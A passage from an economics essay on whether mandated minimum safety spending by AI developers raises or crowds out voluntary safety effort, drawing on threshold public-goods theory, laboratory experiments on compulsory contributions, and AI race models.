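| 30 | 39.7% | 67.7% |
| 60 | 39.0% | 30.0% |

One token from each of four people makes only 4 tokens, far short of 15, so the fee itself can't explain the improvement at the lower thresholds. Subjects who might have waited for others to pay apparently gave more once they had to give something. At the threshold of 60, at least three people had to contribute heavily, and the fee didn't help. That comparison had only four groups under each rule, too few to show that the fee did harm. But the later paper by Bchir and Willinger (2013), *An experimental investigation of the provision of a step-level collective good*, also concludes that the fee no longer ensures success at a high threshold.

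The result applies only partly to a safety mandate. Subjects could refuse the fee only by giving up the benefit, but a developer that refuses to fund safety research still benefits if others prevent a catastrophe. A government could imitate the fee by withholding something else from developers that refuse, such as permission to sell a model. It could then reasonably hope that even a small minimum would draw in some developers, but not that the minimum would be enough to meet a demanding threshold.

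### When nobody knows the threshold

Developers don't know how much spending would make AI safe, and this uncertainty can remove their incentive to reach the threshold. Suppose the four developers know only that the threshold lies between 70 and 130, with every point equally likely. Within that range, each unit of spending raises the chance of success by 1/60. If success is worth 40 to each developer, a unit costs the developer that pays for it 1 and brings it an expected benefit of 0.67. No developer will pay voluntarily, so the equilibrium in which each spends 25 disappears.

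With a range of 90 to 110, the same unit raises the chance of success by 1/20 and is worth 2. The developers have a reason to spend a total of 110, or 27.5 each, which is more than they would spend if they knew that the threshold was 100. A little uncertainty can therefore raise spending, but a lot can end it, which happens in this example when the range is wider than 40, the value of success to one developer.

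A required minimum works differently when the threshold is very uncertain. No developer wants to spend more than the minimum, so there is no voluntary spending to crowd out, and the total is always four times the minimum. If the threshold could be anywhere from 70 to 130, a minimum of 17.5 or less still gives no chance of success. A minimum of 25 raises the total to 100 and the chance of success to 50%. Each developer then pays 25 for a benefit worth 20 on average, so all four have a reason to oppose the rule, even if the public gains a great deal. A minimum of 32.5 makes success certain and gives each developer a net gain of 7.5. Developers start to gain once the minimum passes 28, so they might sensibly prefer a strict rule to a moderate one.

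Developers may still spend voluntarily if the threshold might be very low and they get their money back when it isn't met. In *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, Barbieri and Malueg (2009) analyse a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some high limit. They find a single equilibrium, in which each player gives half the difference between what the good is worth to that player and what the others are expected to give. If the others are expected to give 1 more, the player gives 0.5 less, which is the b = 0.5 case from the previous section. An unknown threshold can therefore bring back the partial crowding out that a known threshold removes.

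Experimental results differ on how much uncertainty about the threshold reduces cooperation. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports that in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, groups of ten reached a known threshold 80% of the time but an uncertain one only 7% of the time, and average group contributions fell from about 151 to 77. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 follow-up, no group succeeded even when participants knew the threshold lay between 140 and 160, a range narrow enough that cooperation should in theory have survived.

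Carlsson and colleagues ran a very similar experiment with students in Vienna and found no such collapse. Subjects played in groups of ten, and each had 20 tokens. The first 10 tokens a member contributed cost €0.10 each, and the rest cost €0.50 each. Each contributed token returned €0.05 to every member, and everyone lost €15 if the group missed the threshold. Before choosing, subjects told their group how much they intended to give, but these pledges were not binding. With a known threshold of 150, 60% of groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the average probability of success was 50%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

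Trust may explain the contrast. Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 subjects gave only about half of what they pledged, while the Vienna subjects gave about what they pledged. The earlier experiments began with five practice rounds, in which subjects could learn that people break their word, and the Vienna experiment had none. Carlsson and colleagues can't tell whether this caused the difference. If it did, that weakens the case for voluntary pledges among AI developers, who have had years to learn how far they can trust each other's promises.

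Making promises binding seems to raise contributions. In *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014) let groups facing an uncertain threshold decide by unanimous vote how much each member must give. Total contributions were significantly higher than when members chose for themselves. A mandate is also binding, but it doesn't require the consent of everyone bound by it, as these votes did. The result is therefore better evidence of what developers could do with an enforceable agreement than of what would happen if a minimum were imposed on unwilling ones.

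Groups can also try to find out where the threshold is. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, had pairs of players contribute 0, 5 or 10 each towards a threshold that was equally likely to be 10 or 20. Pairs succeeded 27% of the time. When players could privately buy a hint about the threshold that was right 90% of the time, success rose to 39%, and when each could also see whether the other had bought one, it rose to 50%. The contents of the hint stayed private, so seeing a partner buy one apparently signalled that the partner was serious.

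A compulsory contribution would have done about as well in that game, even without any hints. If both players had to give 5, they would always meet the lower threshold and so succeed at least half the time. But the experiment's designers knew that one of the two possible thresholds was 10. A regulator choosing a minimum for AI developers doesn't know the possible thresholds. This is a reason to spend some of the required money on finding out how much safety work is enough, and to let rivals see who is doing it.

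### When the lowest contribution decides

In all of these games, one player's large contribution can make up for another's small one, but with a weakest-link good, only the lowest contribution counts. Airport security is a common example, since a hijacker can board at the airport with the worst checks.

With a weakest-link good, nobody gains by contributing more than the lowest contributor. If A spends 2, B and C have no reason to spend more than 2 either, even if they would be willing to spend 8 and 20 with partners who did the same. Suppose a law raises A's spending to 5 but doesn't apply to B and C. They now have a reason to raise their own spending to 5, and if they do, the total rises from 6 to 15, although the law directly added only 3. Economists call this crowding in, the opposite of the crowding out that shared research can cause.

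Carlsson and colleagues also ran a weakest-link version of their experiment, in which the group avoided the €15 loss only if every member gave enough. The known threshold was 15 tokens each, and the uncertain ones were 14 to 16 or 10 to 20. In the version based on the group total, the thresholds were ten times as large. The table compares the average chances of success after pledging with what a compulsory 15 tokens from everyone would have guaranteed. The guarantees are calculated from the rules of the game, since nobody has run the experiment with compulsory contributions.

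| What counts | Known threshold | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group total, subjects free to choose | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| Group total, everyone gives exactly 15 | 100% | 52% | 50% |
| Lowest contribution, subjects free to choose | 90% | 46% | 15% |
| Lowest contribution, everyone gives at least 15 | 100% | 67% | 55% |

In the weakest-link game, nine in ten groups succeeded when the threshold was known, because everyone knew exactly how much to give. Almost all subjects (99%) gave 15 or more. Uncertainty hardly changed the average contribution, but a few people gave very little. With the wide range of possible thresholds, 5% of subjects gave nothing and 17% gave less than 15. That was enough to ruin most groups' chances, and in four groups out of ten somebody gave less than 10, which made failure certain.

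A minimum directly raises what those few people contribute. In the wide-range game, a compulsory 15 would have raised the chance of success from 15% to at least 55%, even if everyone who had been giving 20 cut back to 15. Total contributions might fall while the group became safer. The same cutback would matter when the group total counted. In the narrow-range game, subjects had a 74% chance of success without a minimum, but that would have dropped to 52% if a minimum of 15 had led them all to give exactly 15.

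Pledges mattered in both versions. Without them, only 30% of groups met a known threshold, whether success depended on the total contribution or the lowest one. In the weakest-link game with the wide range, the average chance of success was 2%. A compulsory minimum would have its greatest advantage where the parties can't talk or don't believe each other.

### Does AI safety work like this?

Some shared safety research plausibly pays off only past a threshold. A technique that controls today's models but fails on the first model able to evade it might prevent many small harms but not the catastrophe its developers feared. If such a threshold exists, a minimum chosen because companies will accept it could be the worst choice, because it would cost them a significant amount and still be too small to work. ptd's 25% would then make sense only if it led to a higher figure in time.

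But a lot of safety work pays off gradually. Each round of testing finds some faults, and better monitoring catches some misuse. There may also be several thresholds, and Bagnoli and Lipman show that this weakens the incentive to cooperate. In their example, two neighbours value a first streetlight at 1 each and a second at 0.7 each. The first costs 1 and the second another 1.3, so both are worth building. To pay for both, at least one neighbour must give more than 1. That neighbour would be better off giving 1 less, because they would lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them. So the pair never end up with two lights if they pay for everything at once.

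Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to collect the money in rounds, one light at a time, with refunds if a round falls short. ptd's proposed share, which would keep rising as models improve, has a similar structure but no refunds. If the steps shrink to nothing, the game becomes the smooth one in *On the private provision of public goods*, and free-riding returns.

Whether safety work pays off gradually or only past a threshold matters less for developers' incentives when they don't know where the threshold lies. Each extra unit of spending then seems to raise the chance of success slightly, much as it would if the work paid off gradually. The difference still matters to a regulator, because a minimum well below the true threshold achieves nothing, and the regulator may find this out only after a catastrophe.

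The threshold may also rise as models become more capable. Suppose it goes from 100 to 200 for the four developers while success is still worth 40 to each. The minimum at which one of them would close the gap then rises from 15 to 40. If more capable models also raise the stakes, so that success is worth 80, the minimum needed is 30. In both cases, a fixed minimum of 16, which was high enough before, would be far too low. A minimum set as a share of compute would keep up only if the safety work needed grew no faster than developers' compute. Where safety research also makes models more capable, it could raise the threshold further.

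The weakest-link description fits safeguards on developers' own systems, because careful rivals can't make up for a careless company. Shared research can be different, because one developer that finds and publishes a good method may be enough for everyone. In that case, raising the lowest developer's spending does little, and the effort of the best research team matters most.

The comparison is inexact even for safeguards. A catastrophe can come from any developer with a dangerous model, but a small company with a weak model may pose little risk while spending almost nothing on safety. In the first section's example, C spent ten times as much on safety as A. If C's models were far more capable, C could still be the weakest link, and a minimum of 5 for everyone would raise spending only at A. The minimum would have to rise with the danger of each developer's models. It would also have to require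 safeguards specifically, or C could meet it by publishing research and still release an undertested model.

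## What happens in experiments when people are made to contribute a minimum?

In theory, a required minimum can raise total contributions, leave them unchanged, or lower them if people decide the minimum is all anyone expects of them. Economists have tested this with paid volunteers, mostly students, in games where every contribution adds something and there is no threshold to reach.

### The standard game

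In the version used in *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* (Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, 2016), four people each receive 20 tokens, which they can later exchange for money. Each person privately decides how many to keep and how many to put in a group account. Each token in the account pays 0.6 tokens to every member, including those who put nothing in. If the four contribute 0, 4, 8 and 20, the account holds 32 tokens and pays each member 0.6 × 32 = 19.2 tokens.

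| Contributes | Keeps | Receives from the account | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19.2 | 39.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 19.2 | 35.2 |
| 8 | 12 | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

The player who gave nothing earns the most. Each contributed token costs the giver 1 and returns only 0.6, so a selfish player gives nothing whatever the others do. But it returns 2.4 to the group. If all four players gave everything, each would end with 48, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. Economists call this game linear because every token adds the same amount.

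If all the players were selfish, a minimum of 7 would make each give exactly 7 and end with 29.8 instead of 20. But real people give more than selfish players would. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* (Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt, 2014) cites surveys showing that subjects usually start by giving 40–60% of their tokens, then give less as the game goes on, and that about 70% of them give nothing in the last round. So a minimum could displace some voluntary giving. In a linear game, though, other people's contributions don't make one's own any less useful, so a player who cuts back can't be doing it because the group already has enough.

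Many people give because others do. To measure this, Kocher and colleagues used the strategy method, in which each subject first names a contribution and then fills in a table stating what they would give if the other three group members gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. To make both decisions count, the computer picks one member of each group at random and takes that member's contribution from the table, using the average that the other three actually gave. The tables identify free riders, who give nothing whatever others do, and conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. These two types make up about three quarters of people. The tables also measure a subject's willingness to match others separately from their guess about what others will do.

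### Forced giving and crowding out

In Andreoni's nonlinear game, the equilibrium contribution is three tokens out of seven, and making two tokens compulsory does not change it. Andreoni had 108 economics students play 20 rounds in groups of three, with new partners every four rounds. Total contributions averaged 0.57 tokens more per person when two tokens were compulsory. The other 1.43 tokens replaced voluntary giving, a crowding-out rate of 71.5%. The rate rose to 84% in the last round with each set of partners.

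This measure counts only contributions above the minimum as voluntary, so it can show complete crowding out even when nobody gives less. Someone who gives three tokens freely, and still gives three when two are compulsory, counts as a case of complete crowding out because only one of the three is now voluntary. Developers B and C in the first section's example, who stay at 8 and 20 under a minimum of 5, would count the same way. A rate of 71.5% therefore doesn't show that generous people gave less. The total falls only if the rate exceeds 100%.

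A minimum can also raise the average just by blocking low contributions. Suppose three people try to give about 5 and end up giving 3, 5 and 7. A minimum of 5 changes this to 5, 5 and 7, and the average rises from 5 to 5.7 although nobody has become more generous. In *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* (1998), Chan, Godby and colleagues tested how much this matters. They had 60 subjects play in groups of three with 20 tokens each, under minimums of 0, 3 and 5 that varied from round to round. The equilibrium contribution was always 5.

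The average contribution rose with each increase in the minimum. Some of that rise is automatic, because a minimum rules out low contributions. After Chan and colleagues adjusted for this, they found no further effect in two of their three comparisons. People gave more than the minimum could explain only in the comparison most like Andreoni's. A regulator who cares about the total can ignore this adjustment, since forced contributions still count toward it. But the result suggests that most of the subjects who already gave more than the minimum did not change how much they gave.

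The increase Andreoni found may also not be robust. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated his experiment and found almost complete crowding out when the forced contribution was imposed from outside.

### Low and high minimums

Kocher and colleagues had 144 students at Renmin University in Beijing play the linear game twice with different partners, once with no minimum and once with a minimum of either 2 or 7 tokens out of 20. Half the students played with the minimum first, and the order made no significant difference.

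| Minimum | Subjects who gave no more than this freely | Subjects who gave more than this freely | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | from 0.36 to 4.50 | from 10.76 to 9.10 | from 7.58 to 7.69 |
| 7 | from 2.90 to 9.40 | from 12.40 to 12.00 | from 8.44 to 10.92 |

The minimum of 2 tokens had little effect on the average contribution. About 31% of subjects had given 2 or less without a minimum. If they had all moved up to exactly 2 and nobody else had reacted, the average would have risen by 0.5 tokens. Because the other subjects cut back, it rose by only 0.11, which could easily be chance. The minimum of 7 raised the average by 2.5 tokens, more than the 1.7 it would have added if nobody had reacted.

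A minimum contribution of 7 raised the total by 29%, even though it was below the average voluntary contribution of 8.44. If the subjects had wanted only to reach a fixed total, a minimum that low would have added nothing.

The separate results for low and high contributors are harder to interpret. Subjects who gave little without a minimum gave more than required with one, while subjects who gave a lot without a minimum gave less with one, but both changes would happen to some extent anyway. People's contributions vary from round to round, so those who gave an unusually low or high amount in one round tend to give closer to their usual amount in another. The averages for all subjects don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

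### Does it matter who imposes the minimum?

In a second experiment, Kocher and colleagues asked 96 students whether the round with the minimum or the round without it should count, and a computer followed the choice of one randomly selected member of each group. Two thirds preferred a minimum of 2 to none, and 87.5% preferred a minimum of 7 to none. The average contribution rose from 6.58 to 6.83 with the minimum of 2 and from 6.27 to 10.17 with the minimum of 7. Generous subjects cut back less than when the minimum was imposed, and those who gave more than 7 without the minimum gave slightly more with it, although this could be chance. Kocher and colleagues added this experiment later, at a referee's request, and they warn that the students in the two experiments may have differed.

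Martinsson and Persson (2019), in *Public Goods and Minimum Provision Levels*, compared a minimum that groups adopted by majority vote with one imposed on them. Both raised contributions, and the vote made no difference. The paper's earlier version, Martinsson and Persson (2016), reports that the minimum worked mainly by making free riders contribute, without reducing what others gave. A similar study by Isaac and Norton (2013), however, found a substantial benefit when groups set their own minimum. Its subjects played several rounds, whereas Martinsson and Persson's played once, so the benefit may take time to appear. Overall, these experiments give little reason to think that a minimum fails because it is imposed from outside.

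How the rule is described may matter more. In *Minimum Levels and Framing in Public Good Provision* (Martinsson, Medhin and Persson, 2019), some subjects decided how much to give to a public good and others how much to take from it. A minimum reduced voluntary contributions when subjects were giving and increased them when subjects were taking. Martinsson and colleagues ran the experiment in Ethiopia, and nobody seems to have repeated it elsewhere. If the result holds, developers could react differently to a safety minimum than to a cap on capabilities research, even when both leave them with the same choices.

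### Who should pay more?

These subjects all had as many tokens as their partners. AI developers differ greatly in size, so a lawmaker has to decide how much each must pay. Keser and colleagues compared three rules for dividing the same compulsory total among group members. They put 160 students at the University of Göttingen in groups of four that stayed together for 25 rounds. In each round, one member received 10 tokens, two received 15 and one received 20. Each token put in the group account paid every member half of what a kept token paid its owner. Ten groups played under each rule.

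| Rule | Minimum for the player with 10 | Minimum for each player with 15 | Minimum for the player with 20 | Compulsory total | Average total given, rounds 1–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.4 |
| Equal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 38.7 |
| Proportional | 4 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 40.2 |
| Progressive | 2 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 44.7 |

The averages leave out the last five rounds, when giving collapsed in the groups with no minimum. By Andreoni's measure, crowding out was about 90% under the equal rule, 84% under the proportional rule and 65% under the progressive rule.

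The ranking is less certain than it looks. Only the progressive rule produced a clearly higher total than no minimum (p = 0.03, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). The evidence that it beat the equal rule is weak (p = 0.10), and its lead over the proportional rule wasn't significant. Keser and colleagues conclude that the progressive rule did significantly better than all three alternatives, which their tests don't fully support.

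The way contributions changed over time makes the result more convincing. Groups under the progressive rule started at about the same level as the others, giving 38.5 tokens in the first round, compared with 39.0 under the equal rule and 36.5 under the proportional rule. Their contributions rose over the next few rounds, then held roughly steady until near the end. If the gain had come only from compelling richer players to contribute, it should have appeared in the first round.

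Players with 15 tokens had a minimum of 6 under all three rules. The progressive rule was the only one under which they gave significantly more than similar players with no minimum. The more generous half of them also gave more under the progressive rule than under either of the others. Since their own minimum didn't vary, these players were apparently responding to what the rule required of their partners, or to what their partners then gave.

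Within each group, rich and poor players tended to give a similar share of the tokens they had left after the minimum contribution. That share was 61% with no minimum, 58% under the progressive rule, 45% under the proportional rule and 41% under the equal rule. The equal rule took 6 tokens from both the poorest player, who had 10, and the richest, who had 20. The richest players gave less under it than under any other rule. The progressive rule made the richest players contribute half of their tokens, but they still earned an average of 53.2 per round, compared with 50.8 with no minimum, and the poorest players' earnings rose from 43.3 to 52.2.

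A progressive safety minimum would require developers with larger budgets to spend a larger share of them on safety. In the first section's example, C has the largest research budget and spends the smallest share of it on safety, so a progressive rule would mainly affect C. But Keser and colleagues handed out the tokens at random. They warn that if people had to earn their tokens, a heavy minimum might discourage them from earning, as a high tax can. Developers have to raise or earn their budgets, so a heavy safety minimum might discourage them from doing so.

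### When a minimum lowered the total

In all of these games, contributors get part of their money back from the group account. *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good* (Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál, 2025) reports an experiment in which neither the giver nor the giver's group got any money back. Each of the 309 participants, at Masaryk University in Brno, received 1,000 Czech crowns (about €40) and chose how much to spend on offsetting carbon emissions. Each decision had a 10% chance of being carried out.

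Participants were in groups of three and knew that at the end they would see their partners' photographs next to the amounts given. They first chose how much to give with no minimum, then chose again under a minimum of 100 crowns and under a minimum of 300, without knowing which would apply.

Participants gave an average of 344 crowns with no minimum, 411 with a minimum of 300 (20% more), and 320 with a minimum of 100 (7% less). Both differences from the no-minimum average were statistically significant.

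Abraham and colleagues split the participants by how much they had given freely. Among the 150 for whom a random draw chose the minimum, 102 had freely given more than 100 crowns. Under a minimum of 100, their average fell from 439 to 398. The others rose to the minimum but hardly any further, so their increases didn't make up for the cuts. Under a minimum of 300, the 63 who had freely given more than that cut their average from 552 to 521. But the other 87 had freely given only about 153 on average, and raising them to 300 easily outweighed the cuts.

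Some of the cuts by generous participants probably reflect the same ordinary variation that affects Kocher and colleagues' results. To check, Abraham and colleagues had 45 more people make the free choice twice, with no minimum either time. The individual changes they list imply that the average contribution fell by about 7 crowns, compared with 23 under the minimum of 100. Among the 33 people who first gave more than 100, it fell by about 18, compared with about 51 for similar people in the main experiment. Perhaps a third of the generous participants' apparent reaction to the minimum was therefore ordinary variation, although 33 people are too few for a precise figure.

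The next table compares the actual results with what would have happened if everyone below the minimum had moved up to it and nobody else had reacted. The hypothetical results come from applying the arithmetic in the first section's example to the published averages. All figures are percentages of the money or tokens that subjects received.

| Experiment | Minimum | Rise in average if nobody else reacted | Actual change |
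|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues, imposed | 10% | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| Kocher and colleagues, chosen by a member | 10% | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Abraham and colleagues | 10% | +1.1 | −2.3 |
| Abraham and colleagues | 30% | +7.7 | +6.8 |
| Kocher and colleagues, imposed | 35% | +8.5 | +12.4 |
| Kocher and colleagues, chosen by a member | 35% | +13.3 | +19.5 |

A low minimum forces few people to give more, and it adds so little that modest cuts by everyone else can cancel the increase. In all three cases with a 10% minimum, total contributions were lower than they would have been if nobody had reacted to the minimum. With the higher minimums, it would have taken much larger cuts to cancel the increase.

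### Why would people change what they give above the minimum?

People may take a minimum as a sign of distrust. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied a two-person game in which a "principal" benefits from the effort of an "agent" and can require a minimum. According to Kocher and colleagues, agents made less voluntary effort overall when the principal required one. In a follow-up, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) didn't generally find the same effect.

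Distrust between contributors seems to explain little of the cuts in the public goods experiments. If it were the cause, people should cut back most when a fellow member chooses the minimum, but Kocher and colleagues found smaller cuts in that case. In Abraham and colleagues' experiment, generous participants reacted in much the same way whether a random draw or a vote by their group decided between the two minimums. Neither experiment rules out that subjects resented the experimenters for setting any minimum at all.

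Another possibility is that the minimum acts as an anchor, so that people choose amounts closer to it even if it tells them nothing useful. This would explain why generous people gave less when the minimum was low. But generous subjects in Beijing barely changed how much they gave under a minimum of 7, which was also well below the 12.4 tokens they gave without a minimum. Contributions also didn't cluster at the minimum, as one might expect with an anchor. The Göttingen results are harder to explain this way too, because the more generous players with 15 tokens gave more under the progressive rule although their own minimum was always 6.

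People might instead treat the minimum as a norm for how much they ought to give. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people could disobey. Keser and colleagues describe one by Galbiati and Vertova (2008), in which groups of six had a stated minimum but faced only occasional checks, with penalties and rewards too small to make giving profitable. Contributions declined more slowly when the stated minimum was higher, and raising it partway through made them rise again. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch (2013) found that such obligations raised giving in early rounds, but the effect disappeared by the end.

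A norm could explain why a low minimum discourages generous people while a higher one doesn't. Someone who gives 400 crowns and learns that the minimum is 100 may feel they are doing far more than their share. The Göttingen results also fit this explanation, because richer players gave a larger share of their tokens than poorer ones under the progressive rule and a smaller share under the equal rule. The explanation fits less well with Galbiati and Vertova's finding that giving fell no faster after they lowered the stated minimum partway through.

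A minimum may also change what people expect from others. Guaranteeing that nobody will give less than a certain amount should reassure conditional cooperators. The minimum of 300 crowns apparently did so, as participants' average prediction of what their partners would give rose from 363 crowns to 422. But under the minimum of 100, it fell to 286. Participants who had freely given more than 100 expected their partners to cut back by about 20%, while the average participant cut back by only about 4%.

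Those participants may have given less because they expected less from others, or they may have planned to give less and assumed that others would do the same. Abraham and colleagues can't tell which. If people gave less because they were too pessimistic about others, publishing what people actually give would help, and the researchers suggest doing so when a low minimum comes into force. The public reporting in Becker's proposed bill might serve the same purpose.

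Expectations can't be the whole explanation. The tables that Kocher and colleagues' subjects filled in gave the others' average contribution, so pessimism about it couldn't matter. Subjects still gave less in response to generous partners when the minimum was 2 than with no minimum, but when it was 7 they responded to others' giving about as strongly as with no minimum. A low minimum therefore seems to weaken both people's willingness to match others and their confidence that others will give, and a norm is the explanation that best fits both effects.

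### When did the total rise?

A minimum's size relative to what people already give predicts these results better than its absolute size. The 10% minimums were less than a third of the average voluntary contribution, and total contributions barely changed or fell. The 30% and 35% minimums were at least 80% of the average, and the total rose. The compulsory 24 tokens in Göttingen were about two thirds of what groups gave voluntarily, and the result depended on who had to contribute.

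If everyone obeys a minimum set above the old average, the total must rise, whatever their motives. But the minimum of 5 in the first section's example is only half of what the three developers spend on average. The experiments suggest that a minimum at this level could raise or lower the total, and companies may not react as students do.

| Study | Minimum, as a share of what subjects received | Total contributions |
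|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | 29% | Rose by 0.57 tokens per person |
| Sutter and Weck-Hannemann | 29%, imposed | Held, or nearly so |
| Chan and colleagues | 15% and 25% | Rose with each increase in the minimum |
| Kocher and colleagues | 10%, imposed or chosen by a member | Held |
| Kocher and colleagues | 35%, imposed | Rose by 29% |
| Kocher and colleagues | 35%, chosen by a member | Rose by 62% |
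| Martinsson and Persson; Isaac and Norton | 25–30% | Rose |
| Keser and colleagues | 40% of the group's tokens, equal amounts | Held (up 6%, not significant) |
| Keser and colleagues | 40% of the group's tokens, proportional | Held (up 10%, not significant) |
| Keser and colleagues | 40% of the group's tokens, progressive | Rose by 23% |
| Abraham and colleagues | 10% | Fell by 7% |
| Abraham and colleagues | 30% | Rose by 20% |

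## How does a race between developers change the prediction?

The students in these experiments gave up only money when they contributed. AI developers also lose time, because researchers and chips assigned to safety aren't making models more capable. A careful company may therefore fall far behind careless rivals, but it loses little ground to rivals that do similar safety work.

A rival's caution can therefore reduce what a company loses by being cautious itself. Economists call safety spending a strategic complement if each developer spends more when the others spend more, and a strategic substitute if each spends less. The shared research in the second section was a substitute, so b, the amount a developer cuts for each unit that others add, was positive. In a race, safety spending can be a complement, which makes b negative.

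### The race to the bottom

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how a race could reduce safety. Suppose one AI company cuts its safety work to develop faster. Its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, so they have a reason to cut too. Once they have all cut, they are in much the same order as before, but each is building a riskier system. Each company gains by cutting its own safety work, even though every company would prefer that all of them were careful.

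Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but competition doesn't make them abandon safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers have raised the "bottom" in older industries to a level of safety that most people accept. A required minimum would be a direct way to raise it in AI.

On their account, a company's choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will be careful, and on what it loses if the rival isn't. Suppose a careful company earns 4 if its rival is careful and 0 if not, while a careless one earns 3 against a careful rival and 2 against a careless one. Being careful is then the better choice only if the company is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will be careful. If a minimum limits how careless the rival can be, so that being careful alone earns 1 instead of 0, that threshold falls to one half.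 A minimum could therefore lead companies to do more than it requires.

All of this holds only if being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues point out that it may not be, since a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and often does better. If being first is no advantage, the predictions of the earlier sections stand.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the argument in a model that many later papers build on. Each of n teams has an ability to build AI, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level. Success is worth 1 to the winner,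 and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The two effects balance at

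s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose 0.5 each and five teams choose 0.2 each.

The danger also depends on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
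| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% |

When teams know everyone's ability, the most able one always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a required minimum, but one is easy to add to their model. Suppose the teams know each other's abilities, e = 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. With no rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it chose more, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping its own safety almost to zero. A minimum of 0.2 for both teams prevents this, so the leader raises its safety by the full 0.2, to 0.5, and still wins, even though it was already above the minimum.

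The same minimum changes nothing if e is 0.5, because the leader already chooses 0.6. It does so because a runner-up that is less bothered by losing won't take such a large risk to win.

The danger in the table rises when teams learn their own ability. If they then learn their rivals' abilities too, it stays the same at e = 1 and falls at e = 0.5. In these examples, making developers publish what they are doing, as some of the proposals would, therefore does no harm if they already know their own ability. Publication can still raise the risk when μ is larger and enmity is high. Later work is more favourable to publication. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that in a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2022), publishing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

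### A contest worked in full

In that model, the highest score wins for certain. In a simpler contest, speed only improves the odds. Two developers have the same amount of effort to divide. One puts a share s into safety and the rest, x = 1 − s, into speed, while its rival puts y into speed. The developer wins with probability x / (x + y), and if it wins, its AI succeeds with probability s. Losing and causing a disaster are both worth nothing. Its payoff is

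(1 − x) × x / (x + y).

At the best x, the gain from a little more speed just balances the loss of safety. Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 2xy − y = 0, so the developer's best response is

x = −y + √(y² + y).

If both developers respond in this way, x and y are both 1/3. Each puts 0.667 of its effort into safety.

Suppose a rule forces one of them to raise its safety share to 0.80, which lowers its speed to 0.20. The other developer's best response is a speed of x = −0.20 + √(0.04 + 0.20) = 0.290, so its safety share rises from 0.667 to 0.710. The forced increase of 0.133 therefore leads to a voluntary increase of 0.043, about a third as large, which is crowding in with b at about −0.33.

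The free developer gives up part of its advantage to be safer, although it could have kept its old speed and won more often. A developer that is already likely to win gains less by going faster and has more to lose from a disaster.

| Rule | Safety shares | Total | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 and 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.333 and 0.333 |
| Minimum of 0.80 for one developer | 0.800 and 0.710 | 1.510 | 0.327 and 0.420 |
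| Minimum of 0.80 for both | 0.800 and 0.800 | 1.600 | 0.400 and 0.400 |

Both developers do better under the common minimum than with no rule. Neither would keep to it voluntarily, because one that dropped back to 0.710 would raise its payoff from 0.400 to 0.420.

A minimum can also crowd in safety effort from a developer that already exceeds it. Suppose one reckless developer would put only 0.50 into safety whatever its rival did. The rival's best choice is then 0.634. A minimum of 0.60 for both binds only the reckless developer, but the rival responds by raising its own effort to 0.652.

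### Which assumptions drive the crowding in?

In this contest, a developer can only spend more on safety by slowing its development. If the regulated developer instead raised extra money to hire safety staff and kept developing as fast as before, its rival would have no reason to respond.

The contest also assumes that safety work helps only the developer that does it. If half of it spills over instead, a winner's chance of success is proportional to its own safety share plus half of its rival's. With no rule, each developer then puts only 0.571 into safety, because it can rely partly on the other's work. Forcing one up by 0.133, as before, raises the other by 0.026, which is about a fifth of the forced increase instead of a third. If all safety work spilled over, the voluntary increase would be only about 8% of the forced one. The incentive to free ride cancels most of the effect of the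 race but doesn't reverse it in this example.

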